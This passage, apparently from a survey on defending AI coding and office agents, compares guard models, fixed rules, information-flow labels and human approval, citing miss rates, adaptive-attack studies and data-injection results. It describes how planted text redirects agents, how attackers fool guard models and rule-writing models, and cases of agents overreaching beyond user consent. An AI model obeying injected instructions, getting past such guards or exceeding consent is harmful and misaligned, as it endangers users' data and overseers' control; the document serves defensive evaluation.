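The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

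BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios were based on routine maintenance jobs, and the requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 overreaching actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the guard, because the fixed rules had already allowed them. The guard missed 70% of the overreaching actions that did reach it. Part of the gap with Anthropic's 17% miss rate may come from how Anthropic collected its cases. It used actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward, which left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

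Anthropic has since strengthened the guard, partly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code project is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with invented attacks before and after the changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The announcement doesn't include a new false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

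### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review, OpenAI's guard for Codex, handles requests to act outside the sandbox. It looks for actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations or deleting data that can't be recovered. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses it alongside a compulsory sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex still asks the user to approve each application it controls on a computer.

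In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and 99.3% of attempts, caused by prompt injection, to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this is a weak test for false alarms because users may have approved some requests without reading them. Human and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and the researchers don't expect it to provide firm guarantees.

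Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when the newest Claude models ran without auto mode, so the test could hardly measure its effect. The results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. The sandbox may have contributed to that reduction, because full access also removes the sandbox. The test excluded the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

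### Labels in mainstream products

Chrome, Claude Code and Codex limit where an agent can act, but their makers' accounts don't describe labels that follow individual pieces of data. That kind of information-flow control has started to appear elsewhere, including in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on software projects and enforces integrity labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how ordinary code labels each comment or code change according to who wrote it and whether a project maintainer has endorsed it. A small reference monitor then hides anything below the project's chosen integrity level from the agent. Maintainers can raise or lower an item's level with an emoji reaction.

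GitHub Agentic Workflows tracks confidentiality too, but doesn't yet enforce it, so its labels can't stop an agent from copying private code into a public project. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes other fixed limits that reduce the damage, including a firewall around the agent and separate containers that keep login credentials away from it.

Microsoft enforces both kinds of label, but only in experimental features. Since May 2026, developers have been able to turn on FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft acknowledges in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that if a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window, also enforces the labels experimentally, but only for selected GitHub tools.

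Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example where labels may do better than a guard model. An agent is answering email for Alex. One message, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Anything the agent writes after reading both carries this label:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex first. A guard model might approve the reply because it looks helpful.

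### How carefully people approve

Most of these systems leave some decisions to a person, who may have information the guard can't get, such as which job the user meant by "my job". Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

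Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

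The testers would have added little to auto mode. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The commands were also more obviously dangerous than the overreach that auto mode tends to miss.

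Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users could choose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove fixed limits. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. An approval system that constantly interrupts people may therefore leave an agent less restricted than one that prompts them only about serious actions.

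People seem to pay more attention when the question is broader. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different approach, but they do appear to read the plans. Microsoft suggests that approval prompts show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the meeting reminder, a single prompt showing the full email would give the user a fair chance of spotting the request for passwords, as long as the assistant hadn't already asked for approval to open the calendar and look up every address.

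## Measuring each layer alone and all together

The overall attack success rate of a combined defence doesn't show how much each part contributed. AgentArmor cut attack success from 41% to 3%, but that result doesn't separate the effect of its fixed label rules from the effect of the model that draws its graph. *LivePI* (2026) describes a two-layer defence for OpenClaw, in which one layer searches incoming text for phrases typical of injections and the other applies a policy to each tool call. Against an agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% of 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with both layers on. The paper reports only this combined result, so the phrase search may have contributed a lot or nothing at all. The researchers also aimed the policy at the kinds of attack in their own test, which makes the result less surprising.

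### Running the same cases four times

To find out what each layer adds, an evaluator runs the same cases with no defence, with the rules only, with the model only, and with both. If ASR stands for the attack success rate:

added by the model = ASR(rules) − ASR(both)

added by the rules = ASR(model) − ASR(both)

The undefended run matters too, because an attack that the agent ignores anyway can't show whether a defence works.

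The order of the work affects the result as much as the four conditions do:

1. The builders develop the rules, prompts and thresholds on one set of cases.
2. They freeze all of these, along with the choice of guard model, and record a digital fingerprint of the files so that others can check that nothing changed.
3. Someone, ideally from outside the team, writes the held-out cases. These include harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a security report that quotes an injection.
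4. The evaluators run every case in all four conditions, and repeat the runs that involve a model because its answers vary.
5. Software records which layers examined each case and what each one decided.

Evaluators should report utility with and without attacks, the false alarm rate and running costs alongside the attack success rate. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those controlling an agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as the baseline. A guard model can also break down, for instance by timing out or returning an answer that the software can't read. Evaluators should report how often this happens and whether the system then fails open.

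### A perfect score that didn't last

A small trial from Brazil shows why the held-out cases and the records matter. Quincozes, Souza and colleagues tested a firewall that sits between an agent and its tools. They presented the work, *Who Guards the Guard?*, at a student workshop of SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian cybersecurity symposium.

The firewall covers reading files, inspecting web addresses and processing tables. Its rules block path traversal, forbidden file types, private network addresses and similar problems, and remove known injection phrases from results. Its guard model cuts each call's arguments down to what the task needs, then strips instructions out of the result. In the combined version, the rules run first. A router then calls the guard model only if the text matches suspicious patterns.

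The team developed the firewall on 19 attacks and four harmless cases. In each condition, they ran every case twice with each of six guard models, which gave 228 attack runs. They then froze the firewall and its prompts and wrote 62 new cases. Of these, 42 were attacks, with three new variants of each of 14 types, and 20 were harmless cases likely to set off false alarms.

| Condition | Attack success, development | Attack success, held-out | Harmless held-out cases preserved |
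|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Rules only | 15.8% | 54.8% | 100% |
| Model only | 53.1% | 50.6% | 92.1% |
| Both | 0% | 54.8% | 100% |

The combination looked perfect in development, but on new attacks it did no better than the rules alone, letting through the same 23. This was because the router had called the guard model in 0 of 744 runs, according to the team's records. The router and the rules that search for injections both looked for patterns the team already knew, so an attack with new wording could get past both. In the formula for joint failure, the guard's failure rate on attacks that the rules missed was 100%, because the router never sent it any of them.

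The development results already gave reason for caution. Rules alone let through 36 of the 228 attack runs, but these were only three distinct attacks, each counted 12 times. All three tried to manipulate the guard model. The published breakdown implies that the guard, working alone, let them through in 20 of the 36 runs. If the router had simply passed them to the guard, about 20 of those runs should have succeeded against the combination, but none did. Quincozes and colleagues explain that they had configured the patterns and the router alongside these cases. The combination therefore stopped all 36 runs more because the firewall closely fitted the known attacks than because of the guard's judgement.

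Even with that zero, the combination both stopped the attack and delivered a useful result in only 120 of the 228 development runs.

#### What the guard model did alone

On the held-out attacks, the guard model's average of 50.6% conceals large differences between models:

| Guard model | Attack success | Harmless cases preserved | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
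| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.9% | 80.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 100% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.9% | 100% | 5.4% |

The models that stopped more attacks also damaged more harmless material. The two GPT-OSS models had let through the fewest attacks during development but turned out worst, so the development results were a poor basis for choosing a guard.

The guard model returned an unreadable answer in 33 of 744 runs, and the firewall failed open each time. The published counts show that all 33 runs were attacks that succeeded. If the firewall had failed closed, the attack success rate would have fallen from 50.6% to 44.0%, and no harmless case in this test would have been affected.

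The trial doesn't establish that the guard model beats the rules. With only 42 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against the guard model is about 39% to 63%, which easily includes the rules' 54.8%. The guard model was also less consistent, with 32 of the 42 attacks succeeding in at least one run, compared with 23 for the rules. An attacker who can retry might therefore prefer to face the guard model.

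The same team wrote both sets of cases, the jobs were artificial, and no agent had to plan over several steps, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about commercial products. The lesson of the broken router applies more generally, because the development results alone gave no reason to suspect a fault.

### Two tempting calculations

It is natural to ask how well the firewall would have done if the router had always called the guard. Multiplying the two held-out rates gives:

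0.548 × 0.506 = 27.7%

This figure assumes that the rules and the guard fail independently. The share of attacks that succeed could be as low as 5.4%, if the guard caught as many as possible of the attacks that the rules missed, or as high as 50.6%, if the guard missed only attacks that the rules also missed. Quincozes and colleagues have published a record of every run, so anyone could narrow the range by counting how often the guard stopped the 23 attacks that the rules missed.

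A second calculation concerns the zero in development. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 228 runs contained only 19 distinct attacks. Running one attack 12 times shows how much the guard model's answers vary, but it provides almost no information about other attacks. The bound is 14.6% with n = 19, compared with 1.3% with n = 228.

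The held-out rate was 54.8%, far above even the second bound. The formula assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the defence will meet, but the development attacks weren't, because the team had designed the firewall with them in mind. Running each of the 19 attacks a thousand times wouldn't have helped, because the first calculation would have given a tiny bound that was just as wrong.

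Even a count of distinct cases can overstate the evidence. The 42 held-out attacks are variants of 14 types, and variants of one type may succeed or fail together. Larger benchmarks have the same problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that AgentDyn's 560 attack cases come from only 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks, with each user task paired with every injection task in its group. For a defence that stopped all 560, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.5% if the cases were independent and 10.1% if only the 28 injection tasks counted as independent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since the same planted instruction can succeed in one task and fail in another.

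### DRIFT: a combination that helped

Another system, DRIFT, did gain from combining its parts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested three components:

- A planner, which is a language model, reads only the user's request. It lists the tool calls that the task should need, in order, with conditions on their arguments.
- A validator checks each call against the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, the validator allows calls that only read data. For calls that change data or contact someone, a model decides whether they fit the request. If they don't, DRIFT asks the user, which the trial counted as a refusal.
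- An isolator, also a language model, reads every tool result and looks for instructions that conflict with the request. Ordinary code then removes them.

For the meeting reminder, the plan would be to read the calendar and send an email. The isolator should delete the planted sentence before the agent reads it. If the isolator misses it and the agent tries to open the private file, that step departs from the plan. The validator would allow it because opening a file only reads data, but the conditions on the email's recipients and attachments could still stop the agent from sending the file.

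The researchers added the parts step by step on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Parts in use | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Isolator | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |
| All three | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The planner alone stopped nearly every attack but also about a third of the agent's ordinary work. The validator recovered most of that work by letting the agent depart from the plan, which also let more attacks through. Adding the isolator blocked three quarters of those attacks and lowered utility by about one point. A builder who has a good isolator can therefore use looser rules, which may help users more than blocking the last few attacks would.

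The parts also tended to miss different attacks. Together, the planner and validator let through 17.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the isolator let through 29.2%. If these failures were independent, using all three parts would reduce attack success from 30.7% to about 1.6% (30.7% × 0.176 × 0.292), close to the measured 1.4%. The failures of LlamaFirewall's two guards overlapped much more, perhaps because both guards look for signs of an attack, while DRIFT writes its plan before any attack appears.

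Models write DRIFT's plan and judge departures from it, so this isn't quite a comparison of rules with a model. The 1.4% is an average over four workplaces, and the rate was higher in banking, where 4.9% of attacks succeeded.

DRIFT used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, about the same as Progent and well under half as many as CaMeL. The simplest fixed control in the comparison, which has the model choose its tools in advance, used fewer tokens than the undefended agent because the agent had fewer tool descriptions to read. It let 7.6% of attacks succeed, and its utility under attack was almost the same as DRIFT's. On these tasks, someone protecting a low-stakes agent could reasonably use that control alone.

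### The same defences on more open-ended tasks

That simple control looks much worse when nobody can predict which tools a task will need. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo does not expose this problem. By their count, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Costa and colleagues' classification for FIDES implies about 20, so the number depends on the definition. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds.

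AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20. Every task includes at least one third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

The researchers ran ten defences on AgentDyn. The table gives utility without an attack and the attack success rate (ASR) for the undefended agent and four of the defences:

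| Defence | GPT-4o utility | GPT-4o ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro ASR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet utility | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 3.1% |

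All four kept attack success low, but mostly by stopping the agent from working. CaMeL can't add a step to its program once the task has begun. Progent made mistakes in assigning permissions among so many tools, and these accumulated until, late in a long task, it was blocking almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best because its validator can approve unplanned calls, but it still completed only about 55% to 70% as many tasks as the undefended agents.

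Model-based filters didn't solve the problem either. One trained detector reduced GPT-4o's utility to zero even without an attack, apparently because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from planted ones. The PromptGuard 2 results show why evaluators need to measure utility both with and without attacks. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, because the software discarded the whole tool result whenever PromptGuard flagged something. Even so, 27.2% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, best balanced utility and security, completing 55.0% of tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. On AgentDojo, its attack success rate was 1.9%.

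#### How far to trust these results

DRIFT and AgentDyn have the same lead author, Hao Li, so independent confirmation that DRIFT outperforms its rivals would be useful. The task counts are also small. Progent's 6.7% with GPT-4o is four tasks out of 60. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. That makes the test easier to run, but it leaves out the user, whom several of these designs rely on when an unexpected step comes up.

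CaMeL's zero may also be due as much to the effort of setting it up as to its design. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) later reported very different figures for Progent and CaMeL, using AgentDojo and AgentDyn together. Progent let 93.7% of harmless runs continue and blocked 88.4% of attacks, while CaMeL had a utility of 31.0% and blocked 99.3% of attacks. The difference comes partly from the AgentDojo tasks and partly from the method. *Agent-Sentry* gave Progent a policy for each agent, based on that agent's tools and data, and applied it to recorded runs, whereas AgentDyn tested Progent on live agents whose permissions changed as they worked. Progent's rule language may therefore be adequate for open-ended tasks if the rules are good, and most of the damage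 in AgentDyn may have come from rules that a model wrote during the runs.

Even carefully written rules can fail when the same action is legitimate in one case and an attack in another. In one office agent that Sequeira and Iqbal examined, the user sometimes wants to email a particular colleague, and in another case an injected instruction would have the agent email the same colleague. A list of permitted addresses must either include her, which allows the injected email, or leave her out, which blocks the user's.

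### How often the combination won

Few trials run the full comparison. At least five from 2025 and 2026 test rules alone, a model alone and both on the same cases, though there may well be others. The SBSeg trial, DRIFT's ablation and a simulation also include an undefended agent. The remaining two score decisions on labelled actions or recorded runs, where having no defence would simply mean missing every attack. (LlamaFirewall and PACE also have four-way comparisons, but LlamaFirewall combines two models and PACE combines two checks made by ordinary code.)

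Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested 170 rules for judging an agent's commands, file operations and web requests. The study compared the rules alone, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) alone, and the two combined. In the combination, anything the rules block stays blocked, the model reviews everything else, and the stricter verdict applies. On 630 scenarios, the rules missed 6.4% of dangerous actions, the model 1.7% and the combination 0.3%. The combination had a higher false-alarm rate, at 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for the rules and 3.2% for the model. Its overall accuracy was also lower than that of the rules, at 90.5% compared with 95.4%, so a comparison based only on accuracy would favor the rules.

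The 0.3% is one action out of 344. If the rules and the model failed independently, we would expect about 0.4 actions to get past both, so one joint miss is too few to show whether their errors overlap. Yang had also added rules for scenarios that the system originally missed, which makes the rules look better than they would on new cases. The model might therefore be more useful in practice than in this trial.

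Agent-Sentry uses its language-model judge much less, for only 3.1% of decisions. A trained classifier first checks the sequence of calls and the origin of each argument. A list of known values then clears some of the doubtful calls, and the judge decides the remaining doubtful calls. The full system missed 3.2% of attacks. Without the judge it missed 3.7% of the attacks it could decide, and the judge alone missed 4.6%. The judge alone raised the fewest false alarms, at 2.0% compared with 3.6% for the full system, so the combination gained very little here except speed. The same model missed 24.5% of attacks with an untuned prompt, so the judge's good result also depended on careful tuning.

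Agent-Sentry lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, as the SBSeg firewall did. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained it on their own benchmark and tested it on runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, its miss rate rose from 3.2% to 9.1% and its false alarm rate from 3.6% to 35.6%.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes a simulation that ran real monitors and tools but replaced the agent's model with a formula for how often it obeys planted text. On single attempts, 63% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 7% with a model-based detector and marks around untrusted text, 4% with a strict monitor, and 0.3% with all defences together. Adding the detector to the monitor cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

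They also simulated a fully hijacked model that tries every attack it knows. Adding the detector to the monitor didn't help, and 23% of attacks succeeded with or without it. The detector's failure follows from the simulation's assumption that such a model always obeys the attacker. The successful attacks used only permitted calls, such as an allowed email with a phishing link in its text. A guard that reads outgoing messages might have caught some of these, but the simulation didn't include one.

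The table gives the share of attacks or dangerous actions that each version let through:

| Trial | Rules alone | Model alone | Both | Did the combination win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSeg firewall, held-out cases | 54.8% | 50.6% | 54.8% | No |
| DRIFT on AgentDojo | 5.4% | 9.0% | 1.4% | Yes |
| AgentTrust, 630 scenarios | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | Yes, with more false alarms |
| Agent-Sentry, its own benchmark | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | Barely |
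| Simulation, single attempt | 4% | 7% | 0.3% | Yes, with lower utility |
| Simulation, hijacked model | 23% | 100% | 23% | No |

In the trials with real models, the size of the gain seems to depend on how much the guard examines. DRIFT's isolator reads every tool result, and AgentTrust's model reviews every action that the rules haven't blocked. Agent-Sentry's judge reviews only about one decision in 32 and adds little, while the SBSeg guard had nothing to examine, so it added nothing. Five trials with such different designs can't confirm this pattern, but a builder who wants to save money by calling the guard less often should first measure which attacks would then bypass it.

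None of the wins in the table comes from attacks written after the defence was frozen. AgentDyn has since tested DRIFT against newer attacks, but only as a complete system, so how much each part contributes against them is still unknown.

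## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Nearly all of these trials used attacks that someone had written in advance. A real attacker can study the defence first and keep changing the planted text until it works. Write S for the fixed attacks in a benchmark and A for every text an outsider could plant. The benchmark measures an average, but an attacker wants the best attack there is:

fixed test = average of P(a succeeds) over all a in S

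greatest risk = maximum of P(a succeeds) over all a in A

A includes every attack in S, so the maximum is at least as high as the average and can be far higher. Suppose a guard model has learned to recognise the wording of every attack in S. The benchmark then gives an attack success rate of zero, but an attacker can get past the guard by using different wording.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Tests with adaptive attacks come closer to the maximum, but nobody can try every text in A. One working attack shows that the defence can be beaten, but a search that finds none may only have been a poor search. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study in image recognition that broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

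### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Each automated attack proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The researchers didn't limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computation that would take.

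Ten of the 12 deal mainly with prompt injection, and the other two with users who try to get harmful answers. The table gives the best automated results for some of the ten:

| Kind of defence | Example | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Further training of the agent's model | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
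| Trained detector | PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Trained detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden second run of the agent | MELON | 95% |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the two prompt-based defences had attack success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had 2%. On AgentDyn, whose attacks are also fixed, Meta SecAlign balanced utility and security better than the other defences tested.

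The defences failed for a few reasons. Training a model on known attacks didn't prepare it for new ones. The detectors are themselves models that an attacker can mislead, and many successful attacks looked like ordinary business, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of harmless material. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing that it compares the agent's normal run with a second run. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even without that knowledge, and 95% of the time with it.

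Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively beat all of them, while the automated search beat 69%. Testing with the automated search alone would have made those defences look safer than they were.

*AutoDojo* notes that Nasr and colleagues tested only defences based on prompting, training and filtering, and no system that limits an agent's actions from outside the model. Their results therefore leave open how well such fixed controls work. The rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks differed and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence.

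Researchers still publish results from fixed attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. On especially vulnerable cases, extra instructions in the prompt cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, while external safety classifiers cut it only to about 44%. Those figures favour the extra instructions, but attack success against the two prompt-based defences in the table rose from about 1% to over 95% once the attacker adapted.

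### Attacking Progent's rule-writer

An attacker facing rules on tool calls has to reach the goal through calls the rules allow or mislead whatever writes the rules, because better wording alone can't get a forbidden call through. In Progent, a language model writes and updates the rules, so it is the obvious target. Narisetty and colleagues report that when Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, attacked that model, the attack success rate stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

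Narisetty and colleagues then repeated the test in their trial with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule-writer, where Progent greatly lowered utility and added many model calls. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces and ran everything three times. They designed their adaptive attack to convince the rule-writer that the harmful call was a legitimate part of the task.

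| Workplace | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the instruction to fool the rule-writer also made it less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. The counts are also small. Going by the published rates, successes with the adaptive attack fell from 13 to 5 in 120 runs in Slack, but rose from 4 to 8 in 216 runs in banking. Workspace doesn't help the comparison, because the small agent ignored the planted text there even without a defence. Leaving it out raises the three averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

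This is limited evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The report covers only one small model and one handwritten attack template, and it has not been peer reviewed. It comes from LaunchSafe, a firm that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and name two stronger tests that they didn't run: attacks that use only permitted calls, and attacks optimised with access to the model's internal values.

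### An automated attacker against whole systems

*AutoDojo* goes further, with ten defences and five agent models. Its attacker is a language model that gets six rounds to improve each injection. It knows the general families of defence but not which one it faces, and it learns only how many of its attempts succeeded. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks:

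| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (trained detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter (model that deletes injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE (traces where each argument came from) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

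The two filters look much worse under adaptive attack, while the four systems that limit the agent's actions stay below 8%. The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because it includes only newly written attacks. A real attacker could reuse an old one, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk.

The DRIFT row is the most informative for anyone combining controls, because DRIFT's three parts had worked well together against fixed attacks. The adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate on all five models, to at most 9.0%. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was 6.4%, close to the 5.4% for the same model when DRIFT used its planner and validator without the isolator. The attacker may have learned to write text that the isolator doesn't recognise, so that only the planner and validator were stopping attacks. But the two studies used different selections of tasks, so only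 a new ablation under adaptive attack could confirm this.

The true rates could be higher than the table suggests. To save money, the researchers developed their attacks on DRIFT and Progent with a cheaper model in the role of the defence's helper, then measured success with GPT-4o in that role. Another automated attack also did better than theirs against DRIFT. PIGuard shows how much the attacker's strength matters: it stopped every fixed attack here, let through 28.0% from this attacker and 71% from Nasr and colleagues, although the agents differed. (Two of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also worked on DRIFT, and four on ROPE, so the results for Progent and CaMeL are more independent.)

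Attack success also depended on how much the user left open. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything ("change my address to" a given address), 31.1% when it left a detail to outside text ("pay the bill in this file") and 54.2% when it left the action itself open ("do the tasks on my to-do list"). When an agent expects to find its task in a document, planted text can pass as ordinary content. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker succeeded in at most 11% of cases against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE for each type of request. Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading when the request names no action, while ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. The requests that left the action open came from only four user tasks, so their exact rates are uncertain, but a company whose staff write vague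 requests should expect worse results than those from a benchmark of precise requests.

### Causes that different defences share

Ji and colleagues read through the records of failed defences to find out why they failed. Three of their six causes concern rules: imprecise control of tools, imprecise control of arguments, and policies with gaps. The other three are:

- Untrusted text reaches a model that was supposed to be isolated from it, by a route the designers overlooked, such as an error message.
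- A model that checks for attacks makes a wrong judgement.
- A model trained to resist one kind of injection does badly on another kind.

These causes can affect different designs. Ji and colleagues found that overlooked routes let untrusted text into the planning models of both CaMeL and IsolateGPT, which gives each task step to a separate model. A combined defence can have the same problem if two of its parts depend on the same isolation.

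Ji and colleagues designed attacks around four of the causes and measured two types of attack on six defences. Success rates rose to between two and five times their earlier level but remained between 1.9% and 5.4%. For MELON, the rate rose from about 1% to 4.5%, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 95% against the same defence. The agents ran on different models, but effort probably explains much of the difference, because Ji and colleagues wrote their attack by hand and didn't optimise it. A low success rate under one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure unless the attackers worked hard, and the same caution applies to Progent's 2.6%.

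Progent's comparison of policies suggests that fixed, handwritten rules give an attacker less to exploit, because there is no rule-writing model for planted text to mislead. Handwritten rules stopped every attack on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. With model-written rules, an average of 2.7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.3% on Agent Security Bench. However, the people who wrote the rules by hand already knew a lot about the tests, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with their rules (72%, compared with 77%).

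### A kind of attack the defences weren't built for

An attacker can also change the type of attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied planted text that misleads an agent about facts instead of giving it instructions. The agent mistakes an outsider's text for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. It still does what the user asked, but relies on false information. In the meeting example, the assistant might believe that a stranger's invitation came from the user's manager.

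The researchers added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and used GPT-5.2 as the agent. Ordinary injections succeeded less than 1% of the time with any of the defences, and even with none. The new attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence:

| Defence | Success of the new attacks | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
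| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

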